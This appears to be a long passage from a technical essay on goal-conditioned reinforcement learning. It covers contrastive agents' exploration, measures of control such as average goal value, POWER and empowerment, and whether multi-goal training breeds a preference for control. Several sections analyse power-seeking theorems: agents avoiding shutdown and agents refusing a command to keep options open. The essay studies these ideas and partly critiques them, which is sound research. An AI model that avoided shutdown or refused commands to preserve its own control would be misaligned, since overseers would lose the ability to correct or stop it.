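The right-hand side is an ordinary discounted return in which each visited state sₜ gives a reward of ψ(sₜ)·ψ(g). A policy that maximizes the score therefore acts as if it were rewarded for visiting states that resemble the goal, even if no episode has ever reached the goal.

At the start of training, the network has not yet learned which states lead to which others, and all the embeddings are nearly the same, so every state resembles any goal. The second step in the account explains why visited states stop resembling the goal.

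The critic has to distinguish the future of one state-action pair from that of another, and a component that all embeddings share doesn't help. Suppose embeddings have length 1, the goal's embedding is (1, 0), and two visited states have embeddings (0.9, 0.44) and (0.9, −0.44). Each has a similarity of 0.9 to the goal, and their dot product with each other is about 0.62, so the critic can barely distinguish them. If training moves them to (0, 1) and (0, −1), their dot product falls to −1, which makes them easy to distinguish, and their similarity to the goal drops to 0. Bastankhah and colleagues prove that training on episodes that never reach the goal drives the shared component to zero, if the start is suitably symmetric and the goal's embedding is held fixed. The agent's hidden reward for places it has already searched disappears, but the embeddings of unvisited places are still similar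 to the goal's, so the agent goes to those places next.

In the final step, the agent switches from exploring to exploiting. Once an episode reaches the goal, the goal becomes a positive example for the states that led to it. Training then raises the similarity of those states to the goal, and the agent follows the trail they form. The researchers observed this in experiments but couldn't prove that the trail always forms.

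### Testing the explanation

The researchers tested whether this depends on neural networks by building a version without any. It stores 16 numbers per state in a table, updates them with the same contrastive rule, and is given the outcome of each action in advance. They ran it on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another. The states the agent visited most became less similar to the goal before the first successes and more similar afterward, as the theory predicts.

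The researchers then replaced the 16 numbers with a separate similarity score for each pair of states. The agent needed about 100 times as many samples and ended up with a low success rate. The researchers conclude that the exploration comes from low-rank embeddings, which are too short for all the similarities to vary independently. Separating one state from others in such an embedding also changes how similar it is to the goal, whereas a separate score for one pair can be lowered without affecting the rest.

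Interventions in a four-room maze give more direct evidence that similarity causes the behavior. When the researchers moved the agent's starting position closer to the goal partway through training, the agent went to the nearest region that resembled the goal, even though a shorter path led to the goal itself. When they gave a patch of floor the same embedding as the goal, the agent often visited the patch and detoured through it even in episodes where it also reached the real goal.

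The opposite intervention produces what the researchers call safety-aware exploration. They set the embedding of every state in one room to −ψ(g), making those states as unlike the goal as possible. The agent avoided the room during and after training and found other routes. They call the results preliminary. The method requires someone to know in advance which states are dangerous and be able to overwrite their embeddings. The protection also depends on the goal the agent is given. For a different goal g′, the hidden reward for entering the room is −ψ(g)·ψ(g′). If the two goals have opposing embeddings, this reward is positive and the room would attract the agent.

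### A temporary effect of pursuing a goal

If the explanation is right, the agent's lid-punching and its visits to every corner of a maze are mostly temporary effects of pursuing one goal, though they might seem to serve some other goal. The hidden reward, ψ(s)·ψ(g), contains the commanded goal, and the agent searches a place because the place still resembles that goal. This also explains why exploration declines once the agent succeeds.

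An impossible goal is a good test for a permanent preference for well-connected states, because the agent can never finish the task and eventually has no goal-related reason to be in one place rather than another. Bastankhah and colleagues ran this test with a tabular agent in the four-room maze, replacing the goal's embedding with a random vector. The agent explored broadly at first, but as it ruled out one area after another, every state's similarity to that vector fell to zero, and the agent ended in an aimless random walk. A permanent preference should have been most visible at that point. This is limited evidence, because an agent with no network can't acquire a preference through faulty generalization. The network agent in the 2024 study instead got stuck on the way to its impossible goal, possibly because the theory holds ψ(g) fixed while the other embeddings change, which a network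 with shared parameters doesn't guarantee.

A comparison with an agent that receives an explicit novelty bonus supports the same conclusion. Such a bonus can distract an agent with endless random change, a problem known as the noisy TV. Bastankhah and colleagues added a random number to the agent's observations in one room of the maze. They also tried a maze with an extra dimension that the agent could move through freely but didn't need. They divided each maze into cells and measured the share of cells each agent visited in 300,000 steps.

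| Maze | Agent with a novelty bonus | Single-goal contrastive agent |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 82% | 90% |
| Random number in one room | 91% | 36% |
| Extra, irrelevant dimension | 65% | 40% |

The agent with the bonus also spent two to four times as much of each episode in the noisy room, even after it had found the goal. The single-goal agent was less easily distracted but still inefficient. The maze with the extra dimension had 1,331 cells, and only 121 were on the level with the start and the goal. Visiting 40% of them means entering about 530 cells, so at least 400 of those were irrelevant to the task.

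Early in training, every state resembles every goal, so agents given different commands would probably explore in much the same way. An observer who tested them only at that stage might mistake this temporary effect for an unconditional drive. Testing them again after they had mastered their goals should tell the two apart.

Even while the wandering lasts, the agent is drawn to places because it hasn't yet ruled them out, not because it prefers control. An unvisited dead end is as attractive as an unvisited junction, and in the corridor an untried exit would attract the agent even with nothing beyond it.

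The method could still plausibly produce a more lasting preference in one way. The detours through the altered patch show that an agent will go out of its way for a state that only resembles its goal. In a trained network, a doorway between two rooms might have an embedding that partly resembles goals on both sides, so that passing through it gave the agent a small hidden reward under many commands. Whether this happens is unknown. Neither study gives a fully trained agent new goals and checks whether it goes out of its way to pass through well-connected places.

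### Networks up to a thousand layers deep

The tests described so far used small networks, typically with two hidden layers. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained contrastive agents with up to 1,024 layers. They used standard techniques to keep the deep networks trainable, such as shortcut connections that let each block of layers make a small correction to its input. The agents had to explore from scratch without demonstrations, and their critic scored actions by the distance between embeddings.

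The score was the number of steps, out of 1,000, that the agent spent near its commanded goal. Networks of up to 64 layers scored 2 to 5 times as high as the usual 4-layer networks on robot-arm tasks, more than 20 times as high in long mazes, and more than 50 times as high on tasks with a simulated humanoid. The largest ratios are partly due to the small networks' low scores. The deeper contrastive agents beat all the other methods on 8 of 10 tasks.

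Performance often jumped at a particular network depth instead of rising steadily, and the agents' behavior changed too. With 4 layers, the humanoid fell over or threw itself toward the target, but with 16 it walked there upright. In a maze with a wall in the way, a humanoid with 64 layers struggled and collapsed, while one with 256 learned to fold forward and lever itself over the wall. Performance in this maze kept improving up to 1,024 layers, though at that size the researchers had to limit the policy network to 512 layers because its training became unstable.

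Increasing depth from 4 layers to 8 improved results more than making a 4-layer network up to eight times as wide. But standard methods based on Bellman updates gained nothing from more than 4 layers, with or without hindsight relabeling.

Part of the improvement came from learning the maze's layout better. In a maze where the agent had to start by moving away from its goal, the 4-layer critic gave high scores to places close to the goal in a straight line, even with a wall in between, while the 64-layer critic gave high scores along the actual route. Deeper networks were also better at combining short trips into long ones. After training only on starts and goals at most 3 units apart, a 4-layer agent could reach only the easiest test goal, 4 units away, whereas a 64-layer agent sometimes reached the hardest, on the far side of the maze.

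Deeper agents also explored more, so they may have done better only because they collected better data. To test this, Wang and colleagues had one agent collect all the experience while two others, one deep and one shallow, learned from it without acting. When the collector was deep, the deep learner did much better than the shallow one, so the extra layers helped even with identical data. Both learners did poorly when the collector was shallow, because the experience covered too little of the environment for the extra layers to help. In preliminary tests on fixed sets of recorded experience, where an agent can't explore for itself, the researchers found little evidence that depth helped, and the 4-layer networks often had the highest success rates.

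## Average value over goals as a measure of control

Testing an agent for an unconditional drive requires some score U(s) for how useful a state is in general. A universal value function supplies one candidate. It scores a state separately for each goal, and those scores can be averaged:

V̄(s) = Σ p(g) V(s, g)

The sum runs over all goals, and p(g) is the probability of goal g under a chosen distribution. The commanded goal doesn't appear in the result, so this average goal value depends only on the state.

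*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) estimates average value over goals with universal value functions and adds it to an agent's reward to discourage side effects. If a network computes value as the dot product of a state embedding φ(s) and a goal embedding ψ(g), the average is φ(s) · ψ̄, where ψ̄ is the mean goal embedding. The same fixed vector ψ̄ therefore gives the average for any state, even if nobody trained the network to compute it.

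### A hub, two rooms and a dead end

A small example with five states shows what the average measures. H is a hub connected in both directions to S and to two rooms, A and B (not the corridor's cells). From S the agent can also step into D, a dead end it can never leave. The agent can always stay put, and its actions always work as intended.

Let V(s, g) = γ^d, where d is the length of the shortest path, and let V be 0 if there is no path. An agent already at its goal has d = 0 and a value of 1. With γ = 0.9 and D, H, A and B as equally likely goals, the values are:

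| Agent's state | Goal D | Goal H | Goal A | Goal B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| S | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.855 |
| A | 0.729 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.860 |
| B | 0.729 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.860 |
| H | 0.81 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9025 |

The hub has the highest average, and the dead end, D, has the lowest by a wide margin. The other differences are small because when two states are one step apart in both directions, an agent in either can step to the other and continue from there, so neither average can be less than 0.9 times the other. Entering D is the only move that can't be undone, and it cuts the average from 0.855 to 0.25. When γ is close to 1, an agent that prefers high averages would mostly be avoiding dead ends.

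Network theorists use nearly the same formula, called decay centrality. As *Axiomatic Characterization of PageRank* (2020) defines it, a node at distance k contributes a^k for some a between 0 and 1, and an unreachable node contributes nothing. According to *Centrality Measures in Networks* (2016), the measure approaches a count of reachable nodes as a goes to 1 and a count of immediate neighbors as a goes to 0. Tsakas (2016), in *On Decay Centrality*, shows that the top-ranked node has the most neighbors when a is low and the shortest total distance to all the others when a is high. A position that ranks high for an agent that discounts heavily may therefore rank lower for one that discounts little.

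### The average doesn't steer the agent

Suppose the agent is in S and its commanded goal is D. Entering D directly is worth 0.9. Going to H first, returning to S and then entering D takes three steps and is worth 0.729. An agent that acts on V(s, g) therefore enters D at once, even though it then loses access to every other state. The drop in the average does not affect its choice because it compares only the values for D.

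An unconditional drive would require the average, or something like it, to enter the choice. Suppose the agent instead moves to whichever available state s′ has the highest V(s′, D) + λV̄(s′). Its three options score as follows:

- Enter D: 1 + 0.25λ
- Stay in S: 0.9 + 0.855λ
- Go to H: 0.81 + 0.9025λ

With λ below about 0.17, the agent still obeys the command immediately. With λ between 0.17 and about 1.9, it stays in S forever, one step from its goal, and with a larger λ it retreats to the hub. A weak drive wouldn't change the agent's behavior in this test, so obedience at S only puts an upper limit on the drive's strength.

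### POWER

The best-known measure of this kind covers arbitrary rewards, not just single goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, start from the idea that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. They draw a reward function R at random, which assigns a reward to every state, and ask how well an optimal agent could do from s. Averaging over reward functions gives the average optimal value. They find two problems with this as a measure of control. It credits the agent for the reward at its present state, which the agent can no longer influence, and it tends to grow without limit as γ approaches 1, because rewards keep arriving. Their measure, POWER, removes both:

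POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[ V*_R(s) − R(s) ]

The expectation E is over the random reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, and the factor in front turns the discounted sum of later rewards into a weighted average.

The paper illustrates this with rewards drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. In a terminal state, the agent receives the same reward forever, so POWER is 1/2, the mean of one draw. In a state where the agent can either stay or move to a neighboring state and stay there, it picks the better of two draws, so POWER is 2/3, the expected maximum, for every γ. A third state also has one neighbor, but the agent can't stay in that neighbor and must step back. If the neighbor has the better reward, the agent can collect it only on every other step, so POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.59 when γ = 0.9.

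The average goal value differs from POWER partly because a goal usually gives reward once, while a reward function can give reward on every step and in many states. Krakovna and colleagues defend single-state goals by arguing that many complex tasks break down into them. For example, an agent that avoids breaking either of two vases can still do a task that needs both. No single goal has a value above 1, so the average can't grow without limit. But it has the other problem that Turner and colleagues identified, because it includes the full value of a goal state the agent already occupies.

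This credit affects the ranking in the five-state example. At γ = 0.3, the dead end has an average of 0.25 and S has only 0.195, although S is one step from two goals and two steps from the others. POWER can be computed for the same four goals using one reward function per goal, which gives a reward of 1 per step at that goal and 0 elsewhere. An agent that starts at its goal then gets the same value as one that starts next to it, because both can be there on the next step and stay. With γ = 0.9, S now ranks above A, as POWER is 0.975 for H, 0.95 for S, 0.9275 for A and B, and 0.25 for D.

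The 2015 definition of universal values, which rewards the agent for entering the goal, gives the same four numbers if staying at the goal counts as arriving on the first step. The ranking of S and A therefore depends on a convention that does not affect how an agent pursues any single goal.

Both measures so far assume an optimal agent. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy would have a person buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say the person has the power to win. A variant of POWER therefore uses the policy the agent would find for each reward. In one example, an agent can end up in any of five final states, but reaching two of them requires finding a particular action for each among an astronomical number. With uniform rewards and γ = 1, its POWER is 1/2 while it acts at random, 3/4 once it can reach three of the final states, and 5/6 once it can reach all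 five. An average of learned values is closer to this variant, and it can rise because the agent has become more competent, even if its position hasn't changed.

### What shared structure in the values suggests

Turner and colleagues also note that Schaul and colleagues' universal value function networks learn regularities across value functions, which suggests that some states are valuable for many different rewards. One example is the four-room grid, whose values the 2015 paper compressed into three numbers per state.

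A network may need only a few numbers per state even when no state stands out as widely useful, so the inference is plausible but doesn't always hold. Values for different goals can be related because one rises as another falls. In the corridor's first two-number embedding, one number is the average value over the exits, which is nearly the same everywhere, and the other number rises toward one exit and falls toward the other. Even where some states do stand out, an agent can learn this without preferring them.

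### The choice of goals

The corridor also shows how much the average depends on p(g). With only the exits as goals, the middle cell has the lowest average of the three inner cells, because being next to one exit and far from the other gives a slightly higher average than being halfway between them. With all five cells as goals, the middle cell has the highest average, 0.94 against 0.922.

POWER has the same sensitivity. Turner and colleagues note that if all the reward is in the terminal state, that state has the most POWER. They therefore ask which states have more POWER under most rearrangements of the rewards, and this approach leads to their theorems about power-seeking.

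Hindsight relabeling makes the issue practical because it takes its goals from states the agent has visited. In the five-state example, an untrained agent that moves at random sooner or later steps into D and stays there. In long episodes, most of the states it visits are therefore D, and so are most of the goals that relabeling produces. The table shows the average goal value under four distributions:

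| Distribution of goals | D | S | A or B | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares of D, H, A and B | 0.25 | 0.855 | 0.860 | 0.9025 |
| Equal shares of all five states | 0.20 | 0.884 | 0.850 | 0.902 |
| 50% D, the rest split among H, A and B | 0.50 | 0.870 | 0.816 | 0.872 |
| 90% D, the rest split among H, A and B | 0.90 | 0.894 | 0.746 | 0.822 |

Adding S to the list of goals puts S's average above A's. When D supplies half of the goals, S's average is almost as high as the hub's, and when D supplies 90%, the dead end has the highest average. The distribution of goals shifts again as the agent improves and spends more time in A and B. An average over the goals in the replay buffer can therefore change during training even if every value V(s, g) stays fixed.

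Relabeling can also distort the average through the way it pairs goals with states. If the new goals come from later in the same episode, the only possible goal for a transition recorded in D is D itself, and V is 1 for that pair. Averaging V over these relabeled pairs would give the dead end a perfect score. The average measures control only if it uses the same goals for every state, including goals the agent never reached from that state.

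The learned values are also least reliable on those pairs. Relabeling with later states never pairs D with A, because the agent can't reach A from D. The evidence that V(D, A) should be 0 has to come from episodes in which A was the commanded goal and the agent got stuck in D. If such episodes are rare, the network has little data to learn this value from, and an overestimate makes the dead end look better than it is.

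### Empowerment

Another way to measure control avoids goals altogether. Daniel Polani and two colleagues introduced empowerment in 2005, and Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, describe it as a formal version of keeping one's options open. It is the largest amount of information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry about the states that follow:

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

In this formula, A is the agent's action (or sequence of actions), S′ is the resulting state, and the maximum is over all the ways the agent could randomize its choice. The mutual information I measures how much learning the agent's action reduces an observer's uncertainty about the outcome. If every action leads to the same outcome, I is zero.

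When actions always work, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in a given number of steps. In one step, the agent can get from H to four states (counting H itself), from S to three, from A to two, and from D only to D.

| State | One-step empowerment | Average goal value | POWER with the same four goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 2 bits | 0.9025 | 0.975 |
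| S | 1.58 bits | 0.855 | 0.95 |
| A or B | 1 bit | 0.860 | 0.9275 |
| D | 0 bits | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Empowerment is higher at S than at A, but the average goal value is higher at A. S has more exits, and the dead end adds as much to its empowerment as any other distinct outcome. A is itself a goal, which raises its average, and S is not. An agent that consistently chose S over A would therefore appear to seek control if measured by empowerment and to avoid it if measured by average goal value, so researchers have to pick a measure before they can count such a choice as evidence.

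Empowerment also depends on the horizon. With two steps, the agent can reach all five states from S, which ties with H at 2.32 bits, while A has 2 bits. With three or more steps, every state except D has 2.32 bits, because empowerment measures where the agent can end up but not how quickly it could get there. Turner and colleagues object that the number of steps is arbitrary, and give an example in which empowerment keeps changing depending on whether that number is odd or even. In another of their examples, two states have equal empowerment at every horizon, although one gives the agent more control over its path. They acknowledge that measuring information about whole paths might solve this.

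Unreliable actions reduce empowerment. If each of two buttons leads to its own room 90% of the time and to the other room otherwise, the agent has about 0.53 bits of empowerment, compared with 1 bit if the buttons always work. In *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, Jung, Polani and Stone (2010) interpret empowerment as the logarithm of the *effective* number of next states. They computed it over three steps for a simulated taxi on a 5-by-5 grid, where moves went in a random direction 20% of the time. The plotted values correspond to about 5 to 16 effective outcomes. Central cells generally scored higher than corners, but scores also rose around a waiting passenger and, once the passenger was aboard, around the destination, because picking up or dropping off the passenger gave the taxi another way to change its environment. These places are also natural subgoals for a taxi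 driver, although the calculation included no reward.

### When options and goals come apart

In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) distinguish potential empowerment, the most information the agent could transmit from a state, from effective empowerment, the amount its present skills do transmit. States with high potential empowerment are often bottlenecks. In a grid with two rooms and a door, potential empowerment was highest at the door and the centers of both rooms when γ was 0.5, but it peaked at the door when γ was 0.95. In another grid, a policy that sought potential empowerment first collected a key that opened more of the map, then went to the center.

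There is also a proven lower bound on the reward an agent can expect from a set of learned skills. Suppose the agent receives a random reward function that favors no state in advance, and picks whichever skill earns the most. Its expected reward is at least about half the information its skills carry, measured in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). The theorem assumes a finite number of states and rewards that follow a bell curve centered on zero.

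This is a lower bound, and a state with more empowerment isn't necessarily a better place to be. Ji and colleagues give a counterexample that compares two reliable options with three less reliable ones. For example, suppose there are three equally likely goals. From state X, the agent can always reach either of two goals but never the third. From state Y, it can aim at any of the three and reaches its target 80% of the time, otherwise landing on one of the other two at random. X has 1 bit of empowerment and Y has about 0.66, but the average chance of success is 67% from X and 80% from Y.

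The guarantee also fails if the rewards favor particular states, as they usually do for an agent with a purpose. Ji and colleagues prove that a state can then offer arbitrarily large amounts of information and almost no benefit. In continuous spaces, the guarantee can fail even when rewards are smooth and don't obviously favor any state. A robot that can place a block in a thousand distinguishable positions, all very close together, has about 10 bits of empowerment. But if the reward changes smoothly with position, every placement earns nearly the same amount.

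*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives a starker example, in which a machine decides which of a person's controls work. One setting gives the person seven switches that affect nothing they care about. The other lets them reach any of their four goals. Over three steps, the person has 9 bits of empowerment with the useless switches but only 3.7 bits with the useful controls.

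The measure that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare with empowerment is close to the average goal value:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

C(s, g) is the probability, possibly discounted, that the person reaches g when pursuing it. With ζ = 1, the formula ranks states in the same order as an average over equally likely goals. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) derives conditions for such a score. Under those conditions, k goals that a person can reach with certainty give a score of log₂ k, the same as the empowerment for k certain outcomes.

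One of the paper's conditions is a preference for reliability, which requires ζ to be above 1. The plain average doesn't meet this condition because it treats one certain goal and two goals with a 50% chance each as equally good. With ζ = 2, the certain goal contributes 1 to the sum and the two uncertain ones together contribute 0.5. If outcomes are deterministic and C = γ^d, however, raising ζ from 1 to 2 has the same effect on the ranking as lowering γ from 0.9 to 0.81.

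C also depends on how the person behaves. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) defines an earlier version of this kind of score, which also uses the chance of success under the behavior the machine predicts. This matters if someone swaps the controls. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a person with two goals who reaches the intended one 90% of the time. After the swap, the person keeps acting as before and never succeeds. The outcome still provides the same amount of information about which goal they were pursuing (0.9 bits), so information alone can't distinguish control from consistent failure.

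Ruiz-Serra and colleagues tested how often the measures disagree in environments that weren't designed to separate them. They generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. Every state offered eight actions, each with random chances of leading to five outcomes, all of which were goals. They ranked the states by empowerment and by a score that rises with the sum of C over the goals. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.58, so the two rankings ordered about four in five pairs of states the same way, ignoring ties. The researchers point out that the test favored agreement because every outcome was a goal, so no state could gain empowerment from outcomes that weren't goals.

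## Whether training on many goals creates a preference for control

A universal value function can encode an average value across goals for every state without that average affecting what the agent does. Something in training has to connect the average to the agent's behavior for an unconditional drive to develop. The agent might have to act before it knows its goal, or the network might default to the average when the goal is missing or unfamiliar. The designers might also reward control directly, or a habit that helps with many goals might persist where it no longer helps.

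### Goals that arrive late

In the earlier five-state example, the agent is in S, one step from both the hub H and the dead end D. Suppose it can make one move before it learns its goal, which is equally likely to be D, H, A or B. Its expected value when the goal arrives is 0.9025 if it moves to H, 0.855 if it stays in S, and 0.25 if it enters D. These are the average goal values of the three states, so this agent should maximize the average goal value.

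An agent could learn this by ordinary Q-learning if its training included steps without a goal. For those steps the target would be

Q(s, a, blank) ← γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′, g′)

where g′ is the goal that arrives next. Over many arrivals, the estimate settles at γ times the average goal value of s′. The resulting preference for H is real but temporary. If the goal turns out to be D, the agent leaves the hub and walks into the dead end.

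An agent can prefer control over reaching its current goal only if its objective also includes later goals. Suppose a new goal replaces the old one every five steps, reaching each goal earns a reward of 1 (discounted for delay), and the agent's objective includes all of them. The agent is in S and its first goal is D. With γ = 0.9, entering D is worth about 1.26 and refusing is worth at most 1.05, so the agent enters D. With γ = 0.99, entering D is worth about 5.8, because the agent can then satisfy only the quarter of later goals that are D. Refusing, waiting at the hub and serving every goal except D is worth about 14.5. The agent therefore refuses, which is optimal under its objective even though the reward has no term for control.

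An observer could easily mistake this for an unconditional drive. Training the agent with a signal that marks the last goal of a series would distinguish the two. An agent that stays out of D only to serve later goals will enter it when the signal shows that no more are coming.

Standard goal-conditioned training doesn't create this incentive. Each update to Q(s, a, g) uses the value of the next state for the same g, and under the 2015 definition the sum of rewards ends when the agent reaches g. Later goals don't enter the calculation, even if the agent will receive them. A designer who wanted the agent to anticipate later goals would have to train it on sequences of goals.

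### Blank and unfamiliar goals

A trained agent given no goal might act as if it had been given an average one. In a two-stream network, this would happen if the blank input's embedding landed near the mean goal embedding. The dot product would then give the average goal value, and the agent would head for the hub. This is a hypothesis about how networks generalize, and there are reasons to doubt it.

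If designers hid the goal in some training samples, the network would learn almost by construction to treat a blank goal as an average over goals, because predicting the mean minimizes squared error when Q(s, a, g) must be predicted without g. Without such samples, a blank is an input the network was never trained on. A row of zeros might be a real goal, the point at the origin of the coordinates. The blank's embedding could also land near D's, and the agent would then enter the dead end. Or the embedding could be zero, which would leave the agent indifferent.

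The answer also depends on whether the agent averages its values or its behavior when given a blank. Many agents have a separate policy network that outputs actions. In S, the best first step is toward H for three of the four goals and into D, the dead end, for the fourth. If the policy network responds to a blank by averaging its usual behavior, the agent enters D one time in four, while an agent that averaged its values would never enter it.

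An unfamiliar goal raises the same questions, except that the network may partly recognize it. Of the results described earlier, only the one from the tabular contrastive agent comes close to a test. Given a random goal vector, the agent searched widely and then drifted into a random walk. A network that headed for the hub when it had no goal might still obey every command it understood, but this behavior could matter in practice if a system often ran without instructions.

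### Rewards for coverage or control

Some agents choose their own practice goals, and designers often want those goals to cover as much of the environment as possible. If the reward for coverage goes to a separate program that picks the goals, the policy that pursues them still earns reward only for reaching them. When a person takes over choosing the goals, the remaining agent has no coverage bonus. If the policy itself receives the bonus, training directly encourages it to prefer coverage.

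Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) suggest in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that a policy trained with a curiosity reward might learn to pursue novel states consistently, even when this conflicts with the goals its designers intended.

The five-state example shows that coverage and control have different effects. Suppose the agent is in S, its goal is D, and reaching D gives a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9, the agent also gets a coverage bonus for each state it enters for the first time. If the bonus is above about 0.22 per state, the best plan is to visit H, A and B before entering D. The agent still reaches its goal because the bonus runs out.

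Suppose that is replaced with a control bonus, given at every step in proportion to one-step empowerment, which is 2 bits at H and 0 in D. An agent that stays at the hub forever earns twice the bonus rate per step, for a discounted total of 20 times the rate. If the rate is above 0.05 per bit, this total exceeds the reward for reaching D, and the agent never goes there. With γ = 0.99, the threshold falls to 0.005. A permanent bonus can dominate behavior even when it is much smaller than the goal reward, because the agent collects it for as long as it stays.

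*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) makes the much stronger claim that a preference for control is built into ideal agents. Earlier accounts treat power as a means to later reward. Hayashi and Takahashi argue that power-seeking can also come directly from an intrinsic drive to reduce uncertainty and keep options open. In their example, two regions offer the same short-term reward but different amounts of control. An agent that considers only that reward may have no preference, while one that seeks empowerment picks the region with more control.

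The argument concerns AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment and plans perfectly. No computer could run it. Self-AIXI, a version that relies more on learning, predicts its own actions instead of searching through every plan. Hayashi and Takahashi write its estimated empowerment roughly as

estimated empowerment = empowerment − mismatch

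where the mismatch measures how far the agent's prediction of its own behavior is from the optimal policy. Learning shrinks the mismatch to zero, which raises the estimate to its maximum. They conclude that an agent that becomes optimal also comes to maximize empowerment.

I don't think the conclusion follows. Removing the mismatch makes the estimate accurate, but it doesn't move the agent to a state where the true empowerment is higher. An agent stuck in D can predict its own actions perfectly and still has 0 bits of empowerment, since every action leaves it in D. The paper is purely theoretical. Its two-region example correctly describes an agent with an empowerment bonus, but someone has to supply the bonus.

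### Habits that serve many goals

A preference for control could develop without any bonus for it, because control helps with so many goals. Ngo and colleagues conjecture that this could happen in future general-purpose systems. Many real-world tasks require acquiring resources, so training on a wide range of tasks could consistently reinforce the goal of acquiring more. Acquiring resources wouldn't have to help with every task, because a policy could learn the general goal along with narrow exceptions. Their examples of how correlations between a goal and reward can mislead a policy include the keys-and-chests agent, which kept collecting keys it no longer needed.

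In the five-state example, moving to the hub, H, is the best first move for three of the four goals from S, A or B, so a network might well learn to go there before it learns to use the goal. But an agent that started in S, always went to H and stayed there would earn an average of only 0.225, compared with 0.855 for one that uses its goal. The keys-and-chests agent received no command and lost little reward in training by favoring keys, whereas a goal-conditioned agent loses reward in most episodes if it ignores its command.

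An agent could keep a more selective habit, obeying every command except those that would take away its freedom of movement. Starting from S, it loses 0.9 when the goal is D and nothing otherwise. If a quarter of commands are for D, the average loss is 0.225, and training would push strongly against the habit. If 1% are for D, the average loss is 0.009, and training might never correct it. Designers have little reason to command dead ends often, so losses this small could be common.

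Hindsight relabeling works against the habit of avoiding dead ends. When the agent enters a dead end D by accident, relabeling turns the episode into a successful example of reaching D. Relabeling therefore rewards the agent for giving up control when the goal is a dead end it reached during exploration, even if nobody ever assigned it that goal.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Several theorems seem to predict a preference for control on general grounds. The best known is from Turner and colleagues, who call their measure of a state's usefulness POWER. They prove that, in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. They define "most" by considering all the ways to reassign any given reward function's rewards among the states, then comparing how many of those reassignments favor one choice with how many favor another.

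The proof relies on swapping rewards between states. If a reward function makes it best to end up in D, exchanging the rewards of D and H makes it best to end up somewhere else. Every reward function that favors D therefore has a partner that doesn't, so those that favor D can't be in the majority. If the agent could remain in several other places, each reward function that favors D has several such partners. Turner and colleagues conclude that an agent that maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future will tend to avoid shutdown, which many models represent as a state the agent can never leave.

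The result also covers single-state goals. In the example, a reward of 1 at one state and 0 elsewhere can be reassigned in five ways, and only one of them makes D the best place to end up.

Turner and colleagues note several limits to their results. The theorems describe optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments. Gaining more POWER can be suboptimal for most reward functions, because POWER depends on mean value, which a few very large gains can raise. An agent that tends not to stay in a given state may still pass through it. Designers also don't choose reward functions by shuffling them, so behavior that is optimal under most reassignments of reward isn't necessarily likely in practice.

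Krakovna and Kramar (2023) address part of this last gap in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They define the training-compatible goal set as every reward function under which the trained agent's actions in its training states are optimal. In the video game *CoinRun*, for example, the coin is always at the end of the level during training, so rewarding the coin and rewarding the end of the level are both compatible with the agent's actions. They assume that training picks the agent's goal at random from this set.

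Now put the agent in a new situation where one action shuts it down. Assume that it can't get back to any state it saw in training, that no reward is negative, and that it cares enough about the future. The argument then has three steps:

1. Suppose the agent's reward function makes shutdown optimal. The agent collects the shutdown state's reward only once, but it could return to some other state again and again. For shutdown to be optimal anyway, its reward must be larger than that other state's.
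2. Swap the two rewards. The agent can now collect the larger reward repeatedly, so it avoids shutdown.
3. Neither state appeared in training, so the swap doesn't change what the agent should have done there. The new reward function is also in the training-compatible set.

If the agent can revisit n states often enough, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals lead it to avoid shutdown. With nine such states, that is at least 90%.

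The weakest premise is the random choice, which Krakovna and Kramar list among the assumptions that future work should relax. Neural networks don't sample evenly from everything that fits their training. They tend to extend patterns they have already learned. If an agent that has followed thousands of different commands keeps following commands in new situations, nearly all the reward functions in the count are irrelevant. Whether it does is an empirical question that the theorem can't settle.

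### Objections to counting goals

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, criticizes this style of argument. He mainly disputes the claim that AI systems will seek enough power to disempower humanity, but several of his points also apply to small agents. He separates the claim that something would help an agent achieve its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he has other values. Likewise, the hub helps with most commands, but this doesn't show that an agent will seek it when its command doesn't require it.

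Another objection is to the counting used in the theorems. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move through freely but never leave. Counting reward functions then suggests that most agents will choose to enter. If the theorems' defenders accept this, designers can remove the danger by adding a Dreamland. If the defenders reply that a sensible agent would see all those states as much the same, they give up the counting that made shutdown look unattractive.

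The average goal value has the same weakness. We can replace D with a Dreamland of 100 states, each one step from all the others, and make one of them the entrance from S. If we count all 100 as goals alongside H, A and B, then with γ = 0.9 the average is about 0.87 inside Dreamland, 0.81 at S and 0.74 at the hub. An agent waiting for its goal would do best to enter Dreamland, even though it can never leave. But the count isn't arbitrary for an agent with commanded goals. If its trainers send it to Dreamland 97% of the time, Dreamland is the right place to wait.

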